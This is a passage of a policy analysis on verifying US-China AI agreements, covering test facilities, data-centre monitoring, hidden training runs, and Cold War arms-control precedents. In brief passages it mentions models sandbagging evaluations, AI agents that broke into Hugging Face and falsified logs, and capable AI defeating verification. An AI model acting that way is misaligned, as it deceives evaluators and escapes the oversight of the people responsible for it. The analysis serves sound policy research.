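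The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports doubts that the two governments would use the alert system effectively, partly because private companies are not involved. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a think tank proposal, would include company representatives in the working groups and add a joint review after each incident. There, the receiving government could ask for logs and compare them with its own findings.

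Checking that a developer tested a model is harder. The other side needs to know that the developer ran the test, ran it properly, and later released the same model it tested. Few public records exist. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety results with any release in the past year. Chinese regulators can find out more, but The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* points out that Chinese rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory, as Amodei proposes for American laboratories. Even if they did, Washington would be relying on an evaluator answerable to Beijing.

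Harack and colleagues propose a way around this, a data centre that both countries have inspected and trust. A test there might run as follows:

1. The developer computes a fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's parameters.
2. It loads an encrypted copy of the model into the facility.
3. The other country supplies the test questions, which the developer never sees.
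4. The facility runs the test and releases only the scores and the fingerprint.
5. Inspectors later check that the model in commercial use has the same fingerprint.

Neither side would hand over its secrets, but no such facility exists yet. A model might also do badly on purpose, known as sandbagging, which Harack and colleagues list as an open problem in model evaluation. The fifth step also requires access to the data centres where the developer runs the model for customers.

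A promise to withhold a model from the public is the easiest to check, because any customer can see what is on sale and anyone can download an open-weight model. The US government has already used export controls to take models off the market, and MacCarthy (2026) says in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and restricting them to approved users. But that trend makes checking harder, because an outsider may not know who the approved users are. A developer can also keep a model off the market while using it for research or supplying it to an army. To rule that out, the other side has to know how the developer is using its chips.

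### Ways to find and monitor data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides this task into two parts. Each country has to confirm that the other's declared computing was what it claimed, and that the other did no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. The paper proposes six layers of checks: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. The table adds methods from other studies.

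| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres, from their cooling equipment | Reveal little about the work inside | Yes |
| Electricity records | Heavy, constant power use | Cryptocurrency mines look similar; utilities must cooperate | Yes, with consent |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Misses chips sold before it began | No, though mainly an administrative task |
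| Security features in chips | What each chip ran | Distrust of suppliers; some chips may need replacing | Partly |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | No |
| Power sensors and repeated samples of work | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs a separate computer that both sides trust | No |
| Inspectors | Whether the chips on site match the declaration | May learn other secrets | Yes, with consent |
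| Interviews and protected informants | False declarations, hidden projects | Staff may be loyal or afraid | Yes |
| Intelligence services | Potentially any violation | Third parties cannot easily check the evidence | Yes |
| Secure test facility | A model's scores, without its parameters | Both sides must trust the whole facility | No |

The verification methods that are ready to use either detect large buildings or depend on people disclosing what they know. Most methods that would show what a chip is computing still need development. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the United States to speed up that work so that governments that distrust each other can reach agreements.

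Satellite detection works because big clusters of chips need unusual cooling. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), about 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips draw 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. That building would need cooling towers or water chillers far too large for an ordinary building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a supermarket or a hospital. In the one open study the paper relies on, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below it, but only four of the sites were that small.

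A registry would follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. This is feasible because only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Older chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

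Several methods would record what happens inside a known site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where the data centre connects to the outside world, so that nobody has to trust the individual chips. Inspectors would need further methods to tell from these recordings whether the work complied with the rules. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a simpler check in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too slowly may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

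Auditors could also rerun random samples of the declared work and compare the results. If a developer has falsified a tenth of its records, 44 random samples have a 99 percent chance of including at least one false record, so auditors need to repeat only a small part of the work. They would need the developer's code and data, a trusted computer to run them on, and a way to handle the small differences that can appear when a computer runs the same AI model twice.

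Informants and interviews require none of this technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but cannot say how well the programmes would work against a determined state. An engineer on a secret Chinese project who told an international inspector about it might face prosecution for espionage. Such programmes are likely to work better against a company that deceives its own government than against a government that ordered the deception.

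### How long a hidden training run would take

Suppose a pact limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations, the level Belfield described in 2024 as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny, and one country secretly plans a run five times as large. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is roughly what an H100 achieves in practice. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 3.46 × 10¹⁹ operations per chip per day

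5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3.46 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 14.5 million chip-days

The cheat can use many chips for a short time or fewer chips for longer. The table shows the options for this run and for a much smaller one of 10²⁴ operations. That is the most a developer could use under a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want the United States and China to lead a halt to dangerous AI development.

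| Chips | Power | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ | Run of 10²⁴ | Chance of finding the site by satellite, if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 145 days | 7 hours | High |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 4 years | 3 days | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 40 years | 29 days | Low |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 400 years | 9½ months | Almost none |

The large run is hard to hide. With 100,000 chips, it takes 145 days and needs a 100-megawatt site, which satellites could spot during construction, long before the run begins. With 10,000 chips, the site is about as small as satellites can reliably find, but the run takes four years, and the model would probably be out of date by the end. Sacks's claim is therefore too strong for a limit at this level, though deliberate concealment makes it somewhat more plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips,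 although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

A stricter limit prohibits more of the dangerous projects, but breaches are harder for the other country to detect. A hundred chips would reach a limit of 10²⁴ operations in under ten months, and they fit in a 12-metre container whose cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

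A company may not need to hide a building to cheat. If it had a million declared chips, it could divert a tenth of them to the forbidden run and finish in the same 145 days, at sites that everyone knows about. Even if monitors could account for 95 percent of its computing, the company could finish the run in about 290 days with the other 5 percent. Satellite images can't reveal this kind of cheating, so monitors would need access to records from inside the data centre.

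### Where compute limits fail

The calculation also assumes that training methods stay the same. If developers learned to get equal performance from a tenth of the operations, the run would need 1.45 million chip-days, and 10,000 chips could complete it in 145 days. The site would shrink from 100 megawatts to 10, even with the same chips. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same capabilities, and each cut would bring more small sites within its scope.

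Developers can also improve a model after its main training, for example by training it further on a narrow skill or giving it more computing time to work on each problem. Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit of 10²³ operations for such further training. On the same assumptions, 100 chips would reach that limit in 29 days. A verified record of the original run is therefore weak evidence of what the model can do a year later.

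Training also doesn't have to happen in one place. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each could share the large run, and if they lost little efficiency, they would finish in about the same 145 days as a single site with 100,000. Harack and colleagues assume that this will become practical and that training will become much more efficient. They still believe verification could work, because the rules would cover small data centres as well as large ones. But that depends on finding the small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The Oxford report is persuasive about data centres already being monitored, but much less so about the rest.

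Open-weight models are a harder problem, because a third party could train one further and add the dangerous capability even if Washington and Beijing both kept their promises.

Rules on research would be even harder to check than rules on training, since a small team can test an idea with few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms, some for uncovering secret projects and others for monitoring declared laboratories or chips, and ranks them by an informal judgment of their benefits and drawbacks. In another MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be very difficult to build mechanisms that a highly capable AI could not defeat. The falsified logs in the July break-in show that a system that relies on logs needs protection from the models as well as from their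 developers.

Even perfect verification of a compute limit would show only that a country had complied with it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to show that the limit is related to the danger.

### Why inspection can make an agreement unacceptable

Outside observation works only for large sites, so checking most of the stricter promises requires one country to let the other look inside its facilities. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this need for inspection is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, because an inspector who looks for banned missiles at a base also learns how to attack it.

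Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. A deal must meet a transparency requirement, which is that monitoring is good enough that the arming state expects to lose by cheating. It must also meet a security requirement, which is that monitoring doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than is safe, no amount of inspection will produce an agreement.

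The theory's most surprising result is that without this conflict a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The arming state could accept as much inspection as the deal needed, because being inspected would do it no harm. This gives negotiators the practical aim of finding checks that reveal compliance and very little else.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the conflict is worst when the banned activity is small, quick and similar to civilian work, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. An AI laboratory fits most of this description, except that a large training run needs a very large building. The same chips can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers, and only the software differs. Civilian AI is also an entire industry, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that almost all technology has both military and civilian uses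 and that states do not want arms control to restrict the valuable civilian ones.

The secrets in a frontier laboratory are also unusually valuable. An inspector with full access could learn the training methods, find weaknesses in the company's security or copy the model itself, which would be more useful to a rival than a photograph of a missile. The Straits Times reports that in September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to extract the abilities of American models, which Beijing denied. It is hard to imagine the US government letting Chinese engineers near the parameters. Beijing has a different worry. It follows from Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspection is riskier for a closed state, because it has more to hide about its economy, armed forces and internal security. A data centre that also works for the police or the army would be especially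 sensitive.

Some checks would expose more secrets than others. Satellite images require no permission. A chip registry would reveal roughly how much computing power a country has, which its rival may already be able to estimate. Records of individual training runs could give away methods that cost billions of dollars to develop. Secure test facilities and encrypted records are meant to avoid this by showing the other side whether the rules were followed without revealing the underlying data. Each side would still have to trust that the equipment contained no hidden means of spying. Neither government will easily trust the other country's chips or sensors, so the two would need to vet the designs together before using them.

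### The cost of getting caught

Detection deters only if something bad follows. In its simplest form, the condition is:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a country has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the cost has to be more than four times the gain. With a 90 percent chance, a cost slightly above the gain is enough. Coe and Vaynman's version for two states is:

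δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that the cheat obtains the new capability in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together gain from the deal compared with its collapse. W is what the cheat could expect from a conflict once it had the capability, V is what it would get if punished, k is what it gives up to make the attempt, and δ reduces the value of future results. The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Better monitoring raises τ and helps the deal hold. A more decisive capability raises W and makes cheating more attractive.

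Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins". A government that took this literally would expect to gain so much from cheating on an agreement that almost no punishment could outweigh it. A punishment that takes a year to organise would also come too late to stop a 145-day training run, though it could still make the resulting model less useful.

If a company cheats without its government's permission, that government can punish it under its own law. Washington can fine or shut down an American developer, and Beijing can do the same to a Chinese one. But a state that has ordered a secret run will not punish the company that carries it out. The United Nations Security Council could not impose a penalty either, because both countries have a veto. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who would impose one, because their analysis stops when someone detects a violation.

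That leaves the other superpower to punish a cheat. It can abandon the pact and resume its own development, which hurts the cheat only if the pact was valuable to it. It can also withhold things the cheat needs. For Washington the obvious choice is advanced chips, but it already bars China from buying the best ones, so it has less left to withhold. It would have more leverage if it first sold China chips whose use it could monitor, and Baker and colleagues suggest that verified use could one day replace some blanket export bans. For now, Washington is tightening its restrictions, so China would lose little access to chips by breaking a pact.

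China could respond to American cheating by restricting exports of rare earths, though this would also hurt its own trade. Each government would need convincing evidence before retaliating, and publishing the evidence might expose the spy or the technical method that produced it. Other countries would have to decide whom to believe, and some of them control technology that both superpowers need. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes the machines used to produce advanced chips, and South Korea has two of the three companies that make the fast memory for AI chips.

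## What past arms-control talks between rivals achieved

American presidents have negotiated with Moscow over dangerous technology since the 1950s, and later with Beijing as well. None of the agreements concerned AI, but the negotiators faced the same problems of verifying compliance and punishing violations, often while relations were worse than those between Washington and Beijing today. The table compares ten of these agreements.

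| Agreement | Promise | Length of talks | Checks | Did it hold? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A direct link between Washington and Moscow | About six months | None needed | Yes | Still exists |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | No nuclear tests in the air, in space or under water | Almost five years | Detection from a distance | Almost entirely | In force |
| SALT I, 1972 | A five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Two and a half years | Satellites | Mostly | Expired in 1977 |
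| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Almost no defences against long-range missiles | Two and a half years | Satellites | Mostly; Moscow built one illegal radar | United States left in 2002 |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Rules for warships and aircraft that meet | Seven months | Each navy saw what the other did | Mostly | In force |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | About three years | No inspections | No | In force |
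| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Seven years, with a long break | Inspections until 2001 | For about two decades | United States left in 2019 |
| US-China maritime agreement, 1998 | Regular military talks on safety at sea | Three months from summit to signature | None needed | With interruptions | In force |
| New START, 2010 | At most 1,550 deployed warheads each | About a year | Up to 18 inspections a year for each side | The limits did; the inspections didn't | Expired in February 2026 |
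| US-China cyber promise, 2015 | No state hacking for commercial gain | About two weeks | Intelligence services and security companies | For a few years at most | Never cancelled |

The four agreements that limited the missiles and missile defences of the two nuclear superpowers have all ended. Most of the agreements still in force deal with communication or conduct. The Russian newspaper Kommersant notes in *Садитесь, тройка!* that Washington and Moscow have had no treaty limiting their arsenals, and no talks about one, since New START expired, but that several Cold War agreements on avoiding accidents and misunderstandings remain in force.

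### Hotlines, accident reports and rules at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The following June, the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a teleprinter hotline between their capitals. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and US aircraft took off to help it. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft were flying, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

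The closest precedent for the AI incident channel is an agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 30 September 1971, which Kommersant lists among the surviving agreements. Each side promised to tell the other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Because the agreement includes unexplained incidents, a government must give warning before it knows what happened or who was to blame. A similar clause in an AI agreement would have covered the days in July when OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the armed forces owned every weapon that the 1971 agreement covered, so each government could expect its own officers to report an accident, whereas an AI accident is more likely to begin inside a company.

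The Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with deliberate harassment between American and Soviet warships, which in the late 1960s came so close to each other that some collided. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships, to signal their manoeuvres, and to meet every year to review what had gone wrong. The agreement needed no inspectors because the crew of the targeted ship would see any violation. Dangerous encounters became rarer, and the yearly meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 ended many other contacts.

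That routine was probably as valuable as the rules, because officers who already knew each other could settle a complaint without involving their presidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) recommend something similar for AI in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

### Limits that satellites could check

Disagreement over verification limited what the 1963 test ban covered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a complete ban since 1958, but nobody could reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake without visiting the site. Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year, and Moscow offered no more than three. The three countries therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but not underground tests.

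The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it allowed underground testing, and both superpowers carried out more tests after signing it than before. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. An AI pact that covered only what outsiders can see would have a similar gap. It could govern public model releases while internal deployment continued out of sight, as underground testing did.

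Long-range missiles became easier to limit once they could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze, but the Soviets were using the same boosters and launch sites for weapons and for space flight. The United States asked to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the end of the decade the Soviet armed forces were putting their missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. Vaynman and Volpe found in declassified files that American analysts could easily distinguish the two by 1971. The United States then stopped demanding inspections, and SALT I followed in 1972. Better satellites helped too, but they attribute the change mainly to the visible differences between the rockets.

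SALT I limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. The United States and the Soviet Union then fitted missiles with several warheads each, so their arsenals grew even though both countries largely complied with the agreement. A limit on the computing power used for training would encourage the same response, since developers can improve a model in other ways.

The ABM Treaty held for 30 years, with one serious violation. In 1983 American satellites found an enormous Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. Despite good evidence of the violation, Moscow claimed that the radar was for tracking spacecraft and did not admit the violation until 1989, after which it took the radar down.

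### Inspectors inside the other country

The INF Treaty went much further than SALT by eliminating a whole class of missiles and letting each side inspect the other's bases. Preliminary talks began in Geneva in the autumn of 1980. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, as American missiles were arriving in Western Europe, and the two sides held no INF talks in 1984. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection in principle at the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, and Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty 14 months later.

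Inspectors had several jobs:

1. They confirmed the numbers and locations that each side had declared.
2. They watched crews destroy the missiles.
3. They checked that bases due to close had really stopped working with the missiles.
4. They returned at short notice to declared and formerly declared sites.
5. They watched the gates of one factory in each country.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty let American inspectors stay at the gates of the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for up to 13 years, because the factory made a permitted missile with a stage that looked from the outside like part of a banned one. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. American inspectors witnessed the elimination of 1,846 Soviet missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

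The INF Treaty's total ban on a class of US and Soviet missiles made inspection easier, because finding a single missile was enough to prove a violation. Under a cap, inspectors would also have had to count the others. The U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2001) announced the end of inspections, on schedule, on 31 May 2001, but the ban continued. Vaynman and Volpe explain the time limit on inspections as a way to reduce what each side could learn about the other's armed forces.

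The United States complained of Russian violations from at least 2013 and left the treaty in 2019, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. Russia denied the violations. Extending the inspections might not have exposed a new missile, because inspectors could visit only declared and formerly declared sites. Inspections could not have resolved Trump's other complaint, that China had never joined the treaty and was free to build the missiles it banned.

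### How New START wore out

New START shows how inspectors can check a weapon without learning how it works. When inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, the host country could cover the warheads as long as the number remained clear. Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* says these visits were meant to deter either side from loading more warheads than it had declared. Ten of the 18 yearly inspections were for sites with deployed weapons, and the other eight were for sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the U.S. Department of State's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012).

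New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each country 18 short-notice inspections a year. The 1991 START treaty had allowed 28, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* found that each inspection under the newer treaty could cover more. In New START's first year, both countries used all 18 and exchanged 1,800 notifications, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The United States told Russia, for example, whenever a heavy bomber left the country for more than 24 hours. Both countries were within the treaty's limits by the February 2018 deadline.

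Verification under New START, the US-Russia nuclear arms treaty, broke down before the treaty's limits expired. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its part in verification but promised to keep to the limits, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. After that, the United States had to rely on its own intelligence to determine whether Russia was keeping its promise.

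In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says he apparently gave no answer before the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. A few days later Russia said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did (Wolf 2026, citing the Associated Press). Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian negotiator, considered such an arrangement largely symbolic without inspections and expected it to add only a very small degree of predictability (quoted in Straight Arrow News, *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*).

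The main obstacle to a new nuclear treaty is China, which never belonged to the old US-Russia pact. The Trump administration wants China to join, and Bloomberg Government's *End of US-Russia Nuclear Pact Inspires Limits on New Weapons* (2026) describes a growing consensus in Washington that any new agreement must limit China's arsenal as well as Russia's new types of weapon. China refuses, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the US and Russia. The three countries' leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in Shenzhen in November, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply.

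Daryl Kimball's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. China refuses to limit its warheads while its arsenal is smaller, which suggests it might also resist a cap on AI development if it were behind.

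### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it set up no inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and the Soviet Union both had a veto.

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention almost from the start. It ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, hidden behind a network of supposedly civilian institutes known as Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

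For most of two decades, other governments had suspicions they could not prove. The proof eventually came from an informant, which supports the case for whistleblower programmes in an AI pact but also shows how slowly such programmes can work when the government itself is cheating.

In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections. Ryan recalls that the United States rejected the draft in 2001, abandoning a decade of work. American officials argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and US biological defences. Ryan concludes that governments should start designing AI verification early. That is sensible, but the United States objected to disclosure as well as to poor design, and an earlier start would not have removed the objection to disclosure.

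The Biological Weapons Convention made biological weapons illegitimate, and most members appear to have obeyed it. But a single secret laboratory can create the risk, so compliance by most members is not enough.

### Agreements between Washington and Beijing

The United States has had fewer arms-control successes with China than with Moscow, and Washington and Beijing have never agreed to inspect each other's weapons. Their 1998 maritime agreement set up regular meetings between their armed forces but no detailed rules for encounters. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who could discuss the collision. The agreement gave the two countries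 a forum to discuss safety afterwards but no way to handle the crisis.

By 2023 the US and Chinese defence ministries had a secure telephone link. On 4 February that year, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

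China also suspends regular talks to punish the United States over unrelated disputes. It cancelled a round of the maritime talks in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended consultations on nuclear arms control, after only one session, because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Moscow sometimes did the same, as its walkout in 1983 shows, but Beijing has suspended even talks meant to prevent accidents, partly because Chinese officials suspect that better safety arrangements make it easier for American forces to operate near China's coast. An AI incident channel would not have that effect, but Beijing could still close it over Taiwan, whereas a national law on AI companies would remain in force during such a dispute.

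The US-China hacking agreement of September 2015 is the best evidence that China will sometimes change its behaviour after a deal with Washington. Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. China agreed after about two weeks of urgent talks, while the Obama administration was preparing sanctions.

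Intrusions fell, though the agreement may not have been the reason. The security company FireEye counted about 60 network compromises by Chinese groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye pointed to other possible causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, his campaign against corruption and the American indictment of five Chinese officers in May 2014. The groups that remained active may also have become harder to detect.

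The deal may have reinforced a change that Xi already wanted for domestic reasons, and the threat of sanctions may have pushed him further. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise, and that December the Justice Department charged two hackers it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Even so, the promise spread beyond the two countries when the G20 adopted much the same wording in November 2015, two months after Washington and Beijing agreed on it.

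### Why some technologies are easier to limit

Political relations alone cannot explain why Washington and Moscow could agree on missiles but not on other weapons, so Vaynman and Volpe looked for an explanation in the technology. They listed 24 technologies that modern states have used to arm themselves, from machine guns to cyber weapons, and checked the list against the arms-control agreements of 1816 to 2010. Some technologies changed so much over time that they counted them more than once, for a total of 29 episodes.

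They graded each episode on how easily an outsider could tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. They also graded how widely armed forces and the civilian economy used the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | 2 episodes, such as long-range missiles since 1970. States reached agreements in both. | 16 episodes, such as warships and aircraft. States reached agreements in all, though victors imposed 3 of them on defeated countries. |
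| **Military use hard to distinguish** | 6 episodes, such as nuclear technology. States reached agreements in 3. | 5 episodes, such as cyber weapons. States reached 1 agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. |

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and whose inspection would expose other military secrets. Their main example is anti-satellite weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to limit in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so Moscow wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Washington refused but could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about other American systems in space.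 Hostility between the two governments does not fully explain the failure, because they signed SALT II on missiles in 1979 and accepted inspectors under the INF Treaty in 1987.

Vaynman and Volpe judge that AI belongs in the dead zone and that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". This prediction deserves some caution because AI was not one of the 24 technologies they studied, and the five dead-zone episodes are a small sample. They also left out technologies that only improve other weapons or serve as parts of them, and they acknowledge that states usually had little to gain from limiting those.

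Chemical weapons raise a further doubt. Vaynman and Volpe give them the same grades as biological weapons since 1953: hard to distinguish from civilian technology, with few military uses but a huge civilian industry. Yet they place only biological weapons in the dead zone. They exempt chemical weapons because of their narrow military role, but biological weapons also have a narrow one. Chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, but states still agreed to intrusive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a large and secretive civilian industry evidently does not rule them out.

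The theory also assumes that an agreement bans military uses and permits civilian ones, but a pact could instead require tests for every frontier model. Inspectors would then not have to determine whether a model was for civilian or military use. They would still see secrets, so the second half of the problem would remain, and governments would probably demand exemptions for military models.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with a technology rather than whether they have it. The Incidents at Sea agreement did this, and a ban on AI attacks against hospitals would too. They admit that the other side can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a brief failure at a port, but not for an engineered pandemic.

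### Allied rules alongside superpower deals

During the Cold War, the United States negotiated with Moscow while keeping common rules with its allies. From 1949 to 1994, they restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members agreed unanimously on lists of restricted goods, and each enforced them through its own export laws. CoCom continued to operate throughout the talks on SALT I and the INF Treaty, and neither agreement replaced it.

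Enforcement was uneven because it depended on each member's law. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers, and a Norwegian state company supplied the controls. The sale became public in 1987, the year of the INF Treaty. A Japanese court imposed a small fine. Congress then imposed a heavier penalty by banning imports from the subsidiary for three years.

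CoCom is a good precedent for allied controls on chips, but a weaker one for safety rules. It was meant to keep technology from the Soviet bloc, whereas a coalition's testing rules would mainly restrain its members' own companies. Moscow still signed arms agreements with the United States, which was leading the embargo. China may likewise object to chip controls and still find a limited pact worthwhile.

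The INF Treaty is a more direct example of how a coalition and a pact can work together. In December 1979, NATO ministers decided to offer Moscow talks while preparing to deploy 572 American missiles in Western Europe from 1983. Moscow at first refused to talk unless NATO cancelled the deployment, then gave way. The plan gave Washington something to trade. It is less clear that the missiles themselves forced the final deal, since their arrival interrupted the talks for more than a year, and Gorbachev changed Soviet policy after coming to power in 1985.

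The allies also influenced the terms. Washington consulted NATO on its position and insisted that British and French missiles stay outside the treaty. In 1987 Moscow demanded that the United States remove its warheads from 72 West German missiles. Washington would not negotiate about another country's weapons, so Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised separately to dismantle the missiles if the superpowers scrapped theirs. Without that promise, the final weeks of talks might have gone differently. The allies had this influence because the missiles were on their territory or belonged to them. In AI, the Netherlands and South Korea have some comparable influence through the chip supply chain, but most members of a coalition would have to act together to gain it.

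### How two rivals wrote a treaty for everyone else

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the strongest precedent for starting with a pact. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to an 18-nation disarmament conference in Geneva. They had left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Within a year they had agreed on the article and opened the treaty for signature. The treaty now has about 190 members, and all but five of them have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

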